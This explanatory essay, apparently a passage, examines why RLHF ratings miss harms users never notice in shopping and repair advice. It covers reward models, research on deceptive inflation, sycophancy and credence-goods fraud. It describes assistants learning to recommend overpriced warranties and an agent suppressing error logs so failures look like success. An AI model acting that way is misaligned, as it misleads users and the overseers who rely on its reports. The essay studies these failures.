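# Why rater feedback cannot penalize harms users never notice in everyday advice

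## How ratings train an assistant, and what raters of everyday advice can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants use it, or a similar method, to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. A *rater* is anyone whose judgments are used in that training.

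Raters can penalize only the faults they notice. This matters little for a poem or a joke, because the whole product is on the screen. But the quality of advice about which dishwasher to buy, or whether to take the extended warranty, depends largely on facts outside the answer, such as what the same machine costs elsewhere, how often it breaks down, and who earns a commission on the sale. An *unseen harm* is a loss to the user that the rater does not notice when rating.

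### From a choice between two answers to a trained assistant

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimizing the policy, which is the model being trained (here, the assistant). The paper traces the idea to revealed preference theory, a branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

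In the first step, the assistant writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the one they prefer. Suppose someone asks for a dishwasher under $600. Answer A recommends a $549 machine and a $120 protection plan, and explains both at length. Answer B recommends a $429 machine and uses two lines to advise against buying a protection plan. The rater picks A, perhaps because it is more detailed. The training data include the question, both answers and the rater's choice, but not the rater's reason or any facts about dishwashers that the rater didn't know.

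In the second step the company gathers many such choices and fits a *reward model* to them. This is a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The fitting needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

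Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater prefers A is exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)), so it depends only on the gap between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The gap can also be calculated from raters' choices. If 80% of them pick A, its reward is higher by about 1.4.

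Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. Those choices are the reward model's only evidence of quality, so if raters make the same choices whether or not the protection plan is good value, the fitted rewards are the same too.

In the third step the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant toward answers with high scores. Casper and colleagues write the goal as the average reward plus another term, which in many versions penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. Companies repeat the three steps in rounds. No person needs to read the answers in the third step, because the reward model replaces the rater, and its scores miss whatever the rater overlooked. The reward model can also reward a harm that raters overlooked.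 If raters like full answers, and full answers tend to include a protection plan, training pushes the assistant toward recommending protection plans.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, applies the same formula directly to the assistant's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, relative to its probabilities before this training. This removes the need for a separate reward model. DPO still learns from the same rater choices, so it also misses harms that raters don't notice.

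### Three kinds of rater

Paid annotators work through a queue of examples, each with a question, one or more answers, and the company's instructions on what to prefer. They do not see the user's kitchen, car or insurance policy, they will not pay the bill, and they never learn what happened next. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators often earn a fee per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. The fee may not cover the time it takes to look up the going rate for a boiler repair. OpenAI reported in 2022 that roughly half of its annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and someone in Manila has little reason to know what a plumber charges in Ohio.

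Users know much more about their own situation. They know their budget, can hear the rattle in the car, and bear the loss if the advice is bad. But they usually have no second answer to compare with the one they get, and if they press thumbs up or down at all, they tend to do so as soon as they read it. They asked because they did not know the market, and they cannot see a commission or an option that the assistant left out.

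An AI grader is a language model that compares or scores answers according to written instructions. It reads the same text as the annotator but does not tire. It may have a lot of general knowledge about prices and products, some of it out of date, and a developer can let it search the web. Without search, it can judge an answer only from the text and that general knowledge. It has no record of what the user paid, and it does not see the operator's contracts with sellers unless somebody supplies them.

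The table sets out the difference for five common kinds of question.

| Question | What the rater can usually read | What the rater usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Which dishwasher should I buy? | Model, price, features, reasons | Prices in other shops, failure rates, cheaper models left out |
| Which flight or hotel should I book? | Times, fare, a description | Other fares for that day, later fees, a commission from the airline |
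| Is this repair quote fair? | An explanation of the fault, the sum | Whether the part is really broken, what other garages charge |
| Which insurance should I take? | The premium, a summary of the cover | Exclusions in the full policy, how often the insurer refuses claims |
| Where should I put my savings? | A product, a rate, a word on risk | Total fees over the years, better rates elsewhere, what the seller pays for the referral |

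Researchers call this condition *partial observability*, meaning that the rater sees only part of what determines how good an answer was. Casper and colleagues give the example of a robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The annotators judged flat images of a three-dimensional scene, so they could not tell whether the hand was grasping the object or only looked as if it was. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it.

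Raters can also miss errors when the information they need is in front of them. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages and still missed more than half of the critical errors. The experiment did not test shopping advice, but advice about an insurance policy also condenses a long document, and few raters will have unlimited time to read it.

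Casper and colleagues classify partial observability as a tractable problem, one that better methods could reasonably address within RLHF. For everyday advice, that seems right when someone can get the missing fact to the rater, and doubtful otherwise. A rater can easily look up a market price, for example, but only the garage may know whether the part it replaced was still sound.

An assistant whose operator earns money from sellers has further facts to leave out. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on flight booking. A user wants a ticket for a fixed route and date but does not know all the flights available, and the company running the assistant earns a commission on some of them. A *sponsored option*, a product whose sale earns the operator a payment, costs considerably more than the alternative. The conflicts described in the paper include hiding a flaw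 in the sponsored product and failing to disclose the sponsorship. The paper also tests whether assistants conceal a price that compares badly. In each case, the user would need outside knowledge to notice what the answer leaves out. An assistant with no sponsor can also cause unseen harm, for example by recommending an overpriced machine out of ignorance.

### When the user can notice the harm

Users can see some harms before they choose anything. Suppose an assistant recommends a dishwasher 60 centimetres wide for a gap the user said was 45. The user reads the width and presses thumbs down, and an attentive annotator would catch the mistake too. Economists call products *search goods* if buyers can check their quality before buying.

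Users discover other harms when they follow the advice. Suppose the assistant recommends a hotel as quiet, and at one in the morning the guest discovers there is a bar underneath. As far as noise is concerned, a hotel stay is an *experience good*, one whose quality the buyer learns by using it. The guest now has the information that would have been useful for training, but if they rated the answer at all, they probably did so on the day they booked. To get a rating that reflects the stay, the company has to ask again.

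In the strict case of unseen harm, the user never notices the harm, however much time passes. Suppose a driver whose car rattles asks whether a garage's quote for a new suspension strut is reasonable, and the assistant says it is. The new strut stops the rattle, but tightening a loose bolt would have stopped it for a tenth of the price. The driver doesn't know this and would rate the advice highly that day or five years later. Repairs like this are the standard example of a *credence good*, whose buyer cannot tell, even after using it, whether it was the right one or fairly priced.

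The sorting works better for harms than for whole products. One dishwasher can be too wide (visible beforehand), too loud (noticed in use) and overpriced (perhaps never noticed). The sorting also depends on the user, because somebody who checks three shops before ordering will spot the bad price in time. Insurance is harder to sort. The few customers who claim discover an exclusion buried in the policy when the insurer refuses to pay, possibly years later, while everyone else goes on believing they had the cover.

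### Everyday advice, advertising and buying agents in December 2026

Many people now ask assistants questions of this kind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in October 2026. It is less clear how many of them want advice about spending money. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, an OpenAI marketing chief said that 20% of weekly users showed "commercial intent" in August. The total was then just over one billion, so that would be about 200 million people a week. The 20% figure comes from a company that sells advertising, and it is unclear what counts as intent. Wu and colleagues cite a broader measure from a 2025 study, in which nearly half of all interactions with assistants were requests for information or practical guidance, including many that did not involve a purchase.

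In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing finances and dealing with government paperwork.

Advertising arrived in chatbots over the same period. The Schneier on Security essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (January 2026) traces it from Perplexity's experiments in 2024 to Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. It gives the example of a user planning a holiday, who cannot tell whether the airline or hotel chain an assistant recommends is the best choice or whether the operator receives a kickback for mentioning it.

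OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, they ran in 89 countries. Only users on the Free and Go plans see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

OpenAI states that ads are always clearly labeled, appear separately from answers and do not influence them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design consistent with this: one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. If the separation holds, sponsors do not influence the answer that users rate, but a user reading a single answer cannot check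 whether it holds.

Some of the ads are for products whose quality buyers find hard to judge. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), most ads are for categories such as household goods, travel and local services, but approved advertisers in the United States may also promote insurance, mortgages, personal loans and investment services. OpenAI bars ads for debt settlement and credit repair, and shows no ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. It also prohibits misleading claims about prices, but that rule would still allow an accurate ad for an overpriced insurance policy.

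Advertisers get follow-up information that raters lack. OpenAI reports that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or bid for a particular outcome, and that tools for reporting results from advertisers' own systems have become an important part of measurement. These outcomes are the advertiser's, such as a sale, and don't include whether the buyer got a good deal. In September, the company also started testing what OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents, which are sponsored by a business and can talk with users who click its ad.

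Users see less of how a choice is made when an agent buys on their behalf. OpenAI launched such agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month plan and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and that they compete with Meta's popular assistant Muse. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat. So far, ads and Dots reach different customers, because the plans that include Dots have no ads.

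People who shop in person or from a list in a chat window see some of the options they reject, but people who send an agent may see only the item it chose. The order of the options can already depend on things other than the user's interest. When OpenAI added a purchase button to ChatGPT in 2025, eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* noted that, among merchants selling the same product, the assistant might rank those that supported the button higher, while also considering factors such as price and availability.

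Keverenge notes that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Visa and OpenAI are building payment tools that would eventually let agents complete purchases without a manual checkout, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) says users would have settings including spending caps, merchant limits and approval requirements. These controls guard against an agent that spends too much or buys from the wrong place. But a user with a $200 cap who approves a $180 vacuum cleaner still does not learn that another shop had it for $120, and will probably rate the errand a success.

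## Why a harm nobody sees drops out of the learned reward

The overpriced vacuum cleaner gets the same rating as a bargain would, so it has the same effect on training. Three claims are easily confused here: that training does not penalize the harm, that training rewards the harm when it comes with something raters like, and that optimization then makes the harm more common. The last two need conditions that the first does not.

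### What a rater's choice measures

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, change one assumption in the usual theory of RLHF. In the usual theory, raters see everything that happened. Enough comparisons then determine how good every outcome is, up to an added constant that has no effect on which outcome is best. Lang and colleagues let raters see only a part, and use these quantities:

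- G(s), the *true return*, is how good an outcome s was for the user.
- O(s) is what the rater observes of that outcome.
- B(s | o) is the rater's belief, meaning the probability the rater gives to outcome s after observing o.
- (B·G)(o) is the average of G under that belief, or how good things look to someone who has observed o.

Raters then choose between two observations by how good each one looks:

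P(o beats o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with believed value in place of reward. The parameter β measures how closely the rater's choices follow believed value. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very high β the rater almost always picks whatever looks better.

Suppose someone buying a washing machine asks whether to add a £60 warranty that would pay for one £150 repair. Only 2% of these machines fail while the warranty runs, so the warranty is worth 0.02 × £150 = £3, and a user who buys it loses £57 on average. But the rater believes that 40% fail, which would make the warranty worth 0.40 × £150 = £60, exactly its price. So the rater is indifferent between an answer that recommends it and one that advises against it, and picks each half the time.

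The true failure rate does not enter the rater's calculation. If it were 1%, or 78%, the rater would make the same choices.

The training system takes these choices at face value. It assumes that they reflect true return and works backwards to the returns that would explain them. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and if the same outcome always produces the same observation, the system arrives (up to a constant) at

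G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

The system learns how good each outcome looked to the rater. Two outcomes that look alike get the same reward, however differently they turn out for the user. Giving the reward model the true failure rate as an extra input would not change this, because the raters' choices in the data do not vary with it. The result also applies to DPO.

Believing 40% when the truth is 2% is extreme, but people do overestimate how often products break down. *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* (Abito and Salant, 2018) found that people put the failure rate of televisions at about 14% on average, when it was about 5%. Telling them the true rate roughly halved the median price they would pay for a warranty. In a survey reported in *How Do People Value Extended Warranties?* (Huysentruyt and Read, 2008), unemployed people in Brussels gave a median estimate that 33%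 of washing machines would break down in their second or third year, when the actual figure was 12%.

Errors of that size hide part of a harm. Television buyers in Abito and Salant's sales data paid about $90 for a warranty and stood to lose at most about $400. If 5% of televisions fail and a repair costs $400, a $90 warranty is worth $20 and the buyer loses $70. A rater who believes the failure rate is 14% values the warranty at $56 and sees a loss of $34, so about half the harm still counts against the advice. In the washing-machine example, the rater's error is just large enough to hide all of the harm.

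The warranty rater can read the whole answer and is unsure only about future breakdowns. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong in the same way whether people are unsure of what they are seeing or of what will happen later.

### What a pleasing sales pitch adds

When a rater is indifferent about the warranty itself, anything else in the answer can decide the comparison, such as a promise of "peace of mind". Every extended warranty brochure Huysentruyt and Read had seen mentioned that phrase, and in their surveys the emotional benefit people expected best predicted whether they would buy.

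Suppose the answer recommending the warranty includes a reassuring paragraph that raters value at £4. Let β be 0.05 per pound. The chance that an uninformed rater picks the bad advice is then σ(0.05 × 4) = σ(0.2), or 55%. A reward model fitted to that 55% scores the bad advice £4 above the good.

Even if the reassurance is a real benefit worth the full £4, following the advice leaves the user £53 worse off. A rater who knew the failure rate would pick the advice with probability σ(0.05 × −53), or about 7%. Collecting more ratings from uninformed raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 55% rate at which they pick it.

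Whether training rewards or penalizes the bad advice depends on how it is presented. If the bad advice were the plainer of the two answers, training would move the assistant away from it because of its style, and the £57 would still have no effect on the reward.

### What optimization does with a small gap

A 55% win rate sounds harmless. How much it matters depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the ideal result of the training step in which the reward model scores new answers:

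new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(η × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and η is the optimization pressure, which is high when the developer lets the assistant drift far from the model it started as.

In the reward model's units, the £4 gap is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Suppose the assistant recommended the warranty in 20% of its answers before training. That share rises to 23% with η = 1, 65% with η = 10, and 93% with η = 20. Without the pleasing pitch, the gap is zero and the share stays at 20% for every η. An assistant that never recommended the warranty before training would still never recommend it afterward, because in this idealized account optimization reweights the answers a model already gives.

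A developer can also have the assistant draft several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If 20% of drafts include the warranty, and those drafts always score even slightly higher than the rest, then a developer who keeps the best of 16 drafts will end up with one that includes the warranty 97% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested this mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the prediction that behavior shifts toward whichever kind of answer scores higher on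 average. The questions were factual and had known answers, so the experiment does not measure how often reward models give higher scores to advice that leads to bad purchases. A user who writes "I should get the warranty, shouldn't I?" would give the model an incentive to agree as well as to reassure.

Training can also change how answers pitch the warranty. Among those that recommend it, the most agreeably worded gain the most probability, so the £4 figure may change. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), models rewards that omit some of the things a person values, in a world of limited resources. It gives the conditions under which optimizing such a reward without limit makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

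### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues prove a more general result about where this optimization ends up. For any policy, J is the average true return and J_obs is the average of G_obs, or how good the policy's results look. RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors whichever policy has the highest J_obs. For each outcome they define two errors:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), by how much the rater overestimates the outcome

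E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), by how much the rater underestimates it

Their Theorem 4.5 compares the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best one. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, and the same outcome always looks the same to raters, then the RLHF policy shows *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. With deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the RLHF policy's results more than the best policy's, which makes the RLHF policy look better. With overjustification, raters underestimate the RLHF policy's results less than the best policy's, but the RLHF policy sacrifices true results to achieve this.

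For every outcome, the overestimate E⁺ minus the underestimate E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so a policy's average overestimate minus its average underestimate equals J_obs − J. The RLHF policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate than the best policy, a lower average underestimate, or both.

In the warranty example, the best policy is to advise against buying, which has a true and apparent value of £0. The policy that RLHF selects looks £4 better but is £53 worse. Raters overestimate its value by £57, so this is deceptive inflation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if the extra error in its favor is at least as large as the true loss. Here the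 error exceeds the loss by £4, which is what the pitch is worth.

The word "deceptive" does not imply that the model intends to deceive. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately ignores what happens inside the system, and that trial and error is enough to produce the behavior. He compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the furniture. In overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, which takes longer and interrupts their television. A shopping assistant might similarly add three pages of price comparisons for a user who wanted a yes or no.

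In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a setting that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

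If the log shows only the drivers, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the log looks worth 1 − p(5 + r), whereas a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the rater has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honest logging scores higher. Lang and colleagues simulated the training with a range of values, and the agent switched to honest logging exactly at this threshold.

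Strong suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point, but the rater values this at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. The agent instead attempts the installation with full logging, for an average of −2.5 points, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than silence.

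### What remains unknown when the developer knows the rater's beliefs

Part of the trouble is that the training system wrongly assumes raters see everything. Suppose the developer corrects this and knows exactly what raters observe and what they conclude from it. Theorem 5.2 states how much their choices can then reveal. A candidate return function G̃ fits every possible choice if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

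The constant c makes no difference. The set ker B contains every change to the return that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes. The set im Γ contains every return that is a sum of rewards for the states an agent passes through. Their overlap is the *ambiguity*, the set of differences between possible return functions that raters' choices cannot reveal, however many choices the developer collects.

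In the warranty example, the rater might arrive at a 40% chance of failure by thinking the machine is equally likely to be a sound model, which fails 2% of the time, or a poor one, which fails 78% of the time. Buying the warranty loses £57 on the sound machine and gains £57 on the poor one, so the average is zero. But a rater who valued the two cases at +£57 and −£57, or at zero and zero, would make the same choices. Even a developer who knows the 50:50 belief cannot distinguish these raters from their choices alone. Because the advice is a single step, im Γ rules out none of the candidates.

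Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed every time. With a correct model of the rater, training found the best policy in three. In the other, the agent kept suppressing errors. That setting was a software installation with a 50% chance of success and a rater who assigned a 50% probability to a hidden failure. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not errors are suppressed, so the rater's choices can be used to infer only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function fits the data perfectly even if it assigns far too much reward to success with errors suppressed and correspondingly too little to success with normal logging. The theory predicted leftover ambiguity in one of the three successful settings as well, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

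These tests used a simulated rater whose beliefs were known exactly, but no developer knows real people's beliefs that precisely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) looks for methods that don't need such exact knowledge, such as training the reward model only on what the rater saw.

The theorem is about what can be inferred from choices alone. A developer who assumes that users would rather keep £57 than lose it, and looks up the failure rate, can work out the warranty's value without any ratings.

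### Where "cannot" is too strong

Some raters notice the harm, perhaps because they have worked in an appliance shop or looked up the failure rate. Suppose some raters know the true failure rate is 2% and the rest believe it is 40%. The informed raters pick the bad advice about 7% of the time and the others 55%. The reward model is trained only on the pooled result.

| Raters who know the failure rate | Comparisons won by the bad advice | Fitted reward of the bad advice, relative to the good |
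|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | +£4.00 |
| 10% | 50% | +£0.12 |
| 20% | 45% | −£3.77 |
| 50% | 31% | −£16.20 |
| 100% | 7% | −£53.00 |

The good advice wins half the comparisons only once 10.3% of raters know the truth. When 20% know, the reward model penalizes the bad advice by less than £4, even though that advice leaves the user £53 worse off, and a slightly better pitch easily outweighs so small a penalty.

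With 20% of raters informed, the fitted penalty is also only about half the average value that raters place on the bad advice, which is 0.8 × £4 − 0.2 × £53 = −£7.40. This happens because a single reward model fitted to a mixed group of raters ranks answers by how often they win, as in a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and show that the ranking can differ from one based on average value. An informed rater can only vote against the bad advice, however large the loss. Even if the warranty cost the user thousands of pounds, the good advice would still need about 9% of raters to be informed.

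The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the assistant mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

The 10% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If raters valued the pitch at £20, the threshold would be 39%. It also rises when raters choose more carefully, because those with a false belief then pick the answer that is worse for the user more often. With β at 0.5 per pound instead of 0.05, uninformed raters pick the more pleasing answer 88% of the time, and 43% of raters would have to be informed.

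A developer can give more weight to the few raters who recognize a harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of values for each answer, with a wider range when raters disagree. They then score each answer by the low end of its range. They tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, using data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts, while one of their models, using the low end, did so for 13%. This method works only if someone in the data objected, because a harm that no rater notices produces no disagreement.

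Raters can also suspect a harm they cannot see. A rater who distrusts warranties and puts the failure rate at 30% values this one at £45. Even with the pitch, the bad advice now looks £11 worse than the good and loses most comparisons. The bad advice looks worse at any estimate below about 37%, so whether uninformed raters reward or penalize this warranty depends heavily on their guess. But the £11 penalty is the same for the sound machine, where buying the warranty is a mistake, and for the poor one, where it would save the user £57. General suspicion therefore makes the assistant recommend fewer warranties but no better at telling which ones are worth buying.

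Raters may not be able to solve this problem by choosing strategically. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example in which no fixed way of choosing works, and it can be adapted to car repairs. Suppose an assistant can send a driver with a rattling car to either of two garages, or advise leaving the car alone. One garage fits a new part, which stops the rattle 98% of the time. The other charges the same for a second-hand part that it passes off as new, which always stops the rattle but wears out sooner. The rater learns only whether the rattle stopped. If raters prefer the rattle to stop, training favors the dishonest garage, which stops it slightly more often. Preferring that the rattle continue doesn't lead training to select the honest garage either, because it favors leaving the car alone.

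Raters could close the gap between J_obs and J by changing their judgments as the assistant changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the two are equal if a rater knows the assistant's policy exactly, knows how the world works and reasons perfectly from both. Such a rater would give a silent car a lower rating while the assistant was sending drivers to the dishonest garage, and a higher one after it stopped. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. In the warranty example, the rater would need to know how often the assistant recommends cover on machines of each failure rate, and would have to learn this again after every round of training.

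## Expert services whose quality buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century in markets where the person who diagnoses a fault also sells the repair. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence goods" and asked how market conditions and a seller's concern for reputation affect the amount of fraud. Later theorists reached conflicting conclusions from models that looked similar. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, showed that most of the conflict came from different assumptions and worked out when prices alone would keep sellers honest. An assistant trained on ratings is like a mechanic who depends on satisfied customers, so it matters which kinds of fraud leave customers satisfied.

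### Three kinds of fraud

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain the kinds of fraud with a leaking cooler in a car:

- *Undertreatment*: the car needs a new cooler, but the mechanic replaces only the gasket, and a few days later the cooler leaks again.
- *Overtreatment*: a new gasket would have stopped the leak, but the mechanic fits a new cooler.
- *Overcharging*: the mechanic replaces the gasket and bills the driver for a new cooler.

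The driver notices undertreatment when the leak returns. But after overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs as well as after an honest repair, so the driver may never notice the loss. Overtreatment also wastes a cooler. Overcharging only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, unless fear of being overcharged makes drivers put off repairs.

### Why equal markups remove the reason to lie

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory. A buyer has either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and does not know which. The minor treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only the minor problem, while the major treatment costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and a buyer who accepts the offer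 must take whichever treatment the seller chooses.

If buyers can verify which treatment they received, perhaps because the mechanic leaves the old parts in the trunk, the seller has to charge the price of the treatment supplied. The seller's incentives then depend on the markup on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost.

| Posted prices (minor, major) | Markup on minor | Markup on major | What pays the seller best | Buyer's average gain |
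|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 4 | Both pay the same | 2, if the seller is honest |
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | Minor treatment for everyone | −1 |
| 3 and 9 | 1 | 3 | Major treatment for everyone | 1 |

If the minor treatment is priced at 6 and the major one at 8, a seller who cares only about money gives everyone the minor treatment, and half the buyers pay 6 for a repair that doesn't work. With prices of 3 and 9, everyone gets the major treatment, including those who didn't need it. With prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 either way and gains nothing by lying about the diagnosis. Buyers who understand this would accept only the last offer, so a seller who wants customers should post it. In theory, then, verification is enough to make sellers honest, if we also assume that a seller who gains nothing by lying tells the truth.

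Equal markups no longer help if buyers can't verify the treatment. A seller with prices of 6 and 10 can then supply the minor treatment, charge 10 and keep 8. Buyers who expect this would pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns 1 per customer, less than the 1.6 sellers in the experiment received for not trading, so the market should collapse.

The other safeguard is *liability*, a duty to solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. The seller has no reason to overtreat either, because it is cheaper to supply the minor treatment and bill for the major one. The theory therefore predicts that liable sellers will supply the right treatment but charge everyone for the major one.

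Markups also seem to influence sellers outside the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues cite research in which the rate of Caesarean births varied with the difference in fees between Caesarean and normal births. They also cite a study of Japanese doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe, which found that the markup on each drug affected what the doctors prescribed.

### What sellers did in the laboratory

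Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students and ran the game in 16 versions. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. The versions combined four features, each present or absent: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before but learned nothing about other buyers' experiences. With competition, they saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them. After each round, buyers learned their earnings, which revealed whether the treatment had worked and what price they had paid.

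In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the group achieved. Undertreatment is measured as a share of major problems, and overtreatment as a share of minor ones. Overcharging is the share of minor treatments for minor problems for which the seller charged a higher price set for major treatment.

| Rule for sellers | Market | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
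|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 8% | 79% |
| None | Both | 85% | 14% | 64% | 10% | 62% |
| Liability | Baseline | 82% | 84% | – | 3% | 75% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | 72% | – | 8% | 70% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | 92% | – | 6% | 70% |
| Liability | Both | 98% | 96% | – | 13% | 66% |
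| Verifiability | Baseline | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | – |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 30% | 38% | 12% | – |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 34% | 53% | 13% | – |
| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 46% | 36% | 19% | – |
| Liability and verifiability | Baseline | 82% | 81% | – | 3% | – |
| Liability and verifiability | Reputation | 76% | 71% | – | 7% | – |
| Liability and verifiability | Competition | 98% | 88% | – | 12% | – |
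| Liability and verifiability | Both | 99% | 93% | – | 9% | – |

With no safeguards the market shrank but did not collapse, partly because 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds without any incentive to be honest. Buyers still earned only 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out.

Liability worked much as predicted and raised efficiency from 18% to 84%. Overcharging remained widespread, but it cost buyers little because most sellers posted similar prices for the two treatments. Competition lowered prices by about 2 and increased trade, but did not reduce fraud overall.

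Verifiability alone had almost no effect, contrary to the theory. Only about 4% of the price pairs in that version had equal markups, and about 95% made undertreatment more profitable. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller.

Sellers who posted equal markups still gave the major treatment to 40% of buyers with a minor problem. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 either way, while the buyer keeps 6 after a minor treatment and 2 after a major one. Overtreating therefore closes the gap without reducing the seller's earnings.

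Real sellers often examine the problem before they quote a price, and buyers can refuse the offer. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) reproduced these conditions in an experiment, reported in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*. Sellers were liable for fixing the problem, and they sometimes mistook a mild problem for a severe one. About 60% of the sellers who saw a mild problem exaggerated it, and buyers accepted about 80% of high-priced offers. Undercover visits to garages and dentists have also found unneeded work.

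### What reputation can and cannot punish

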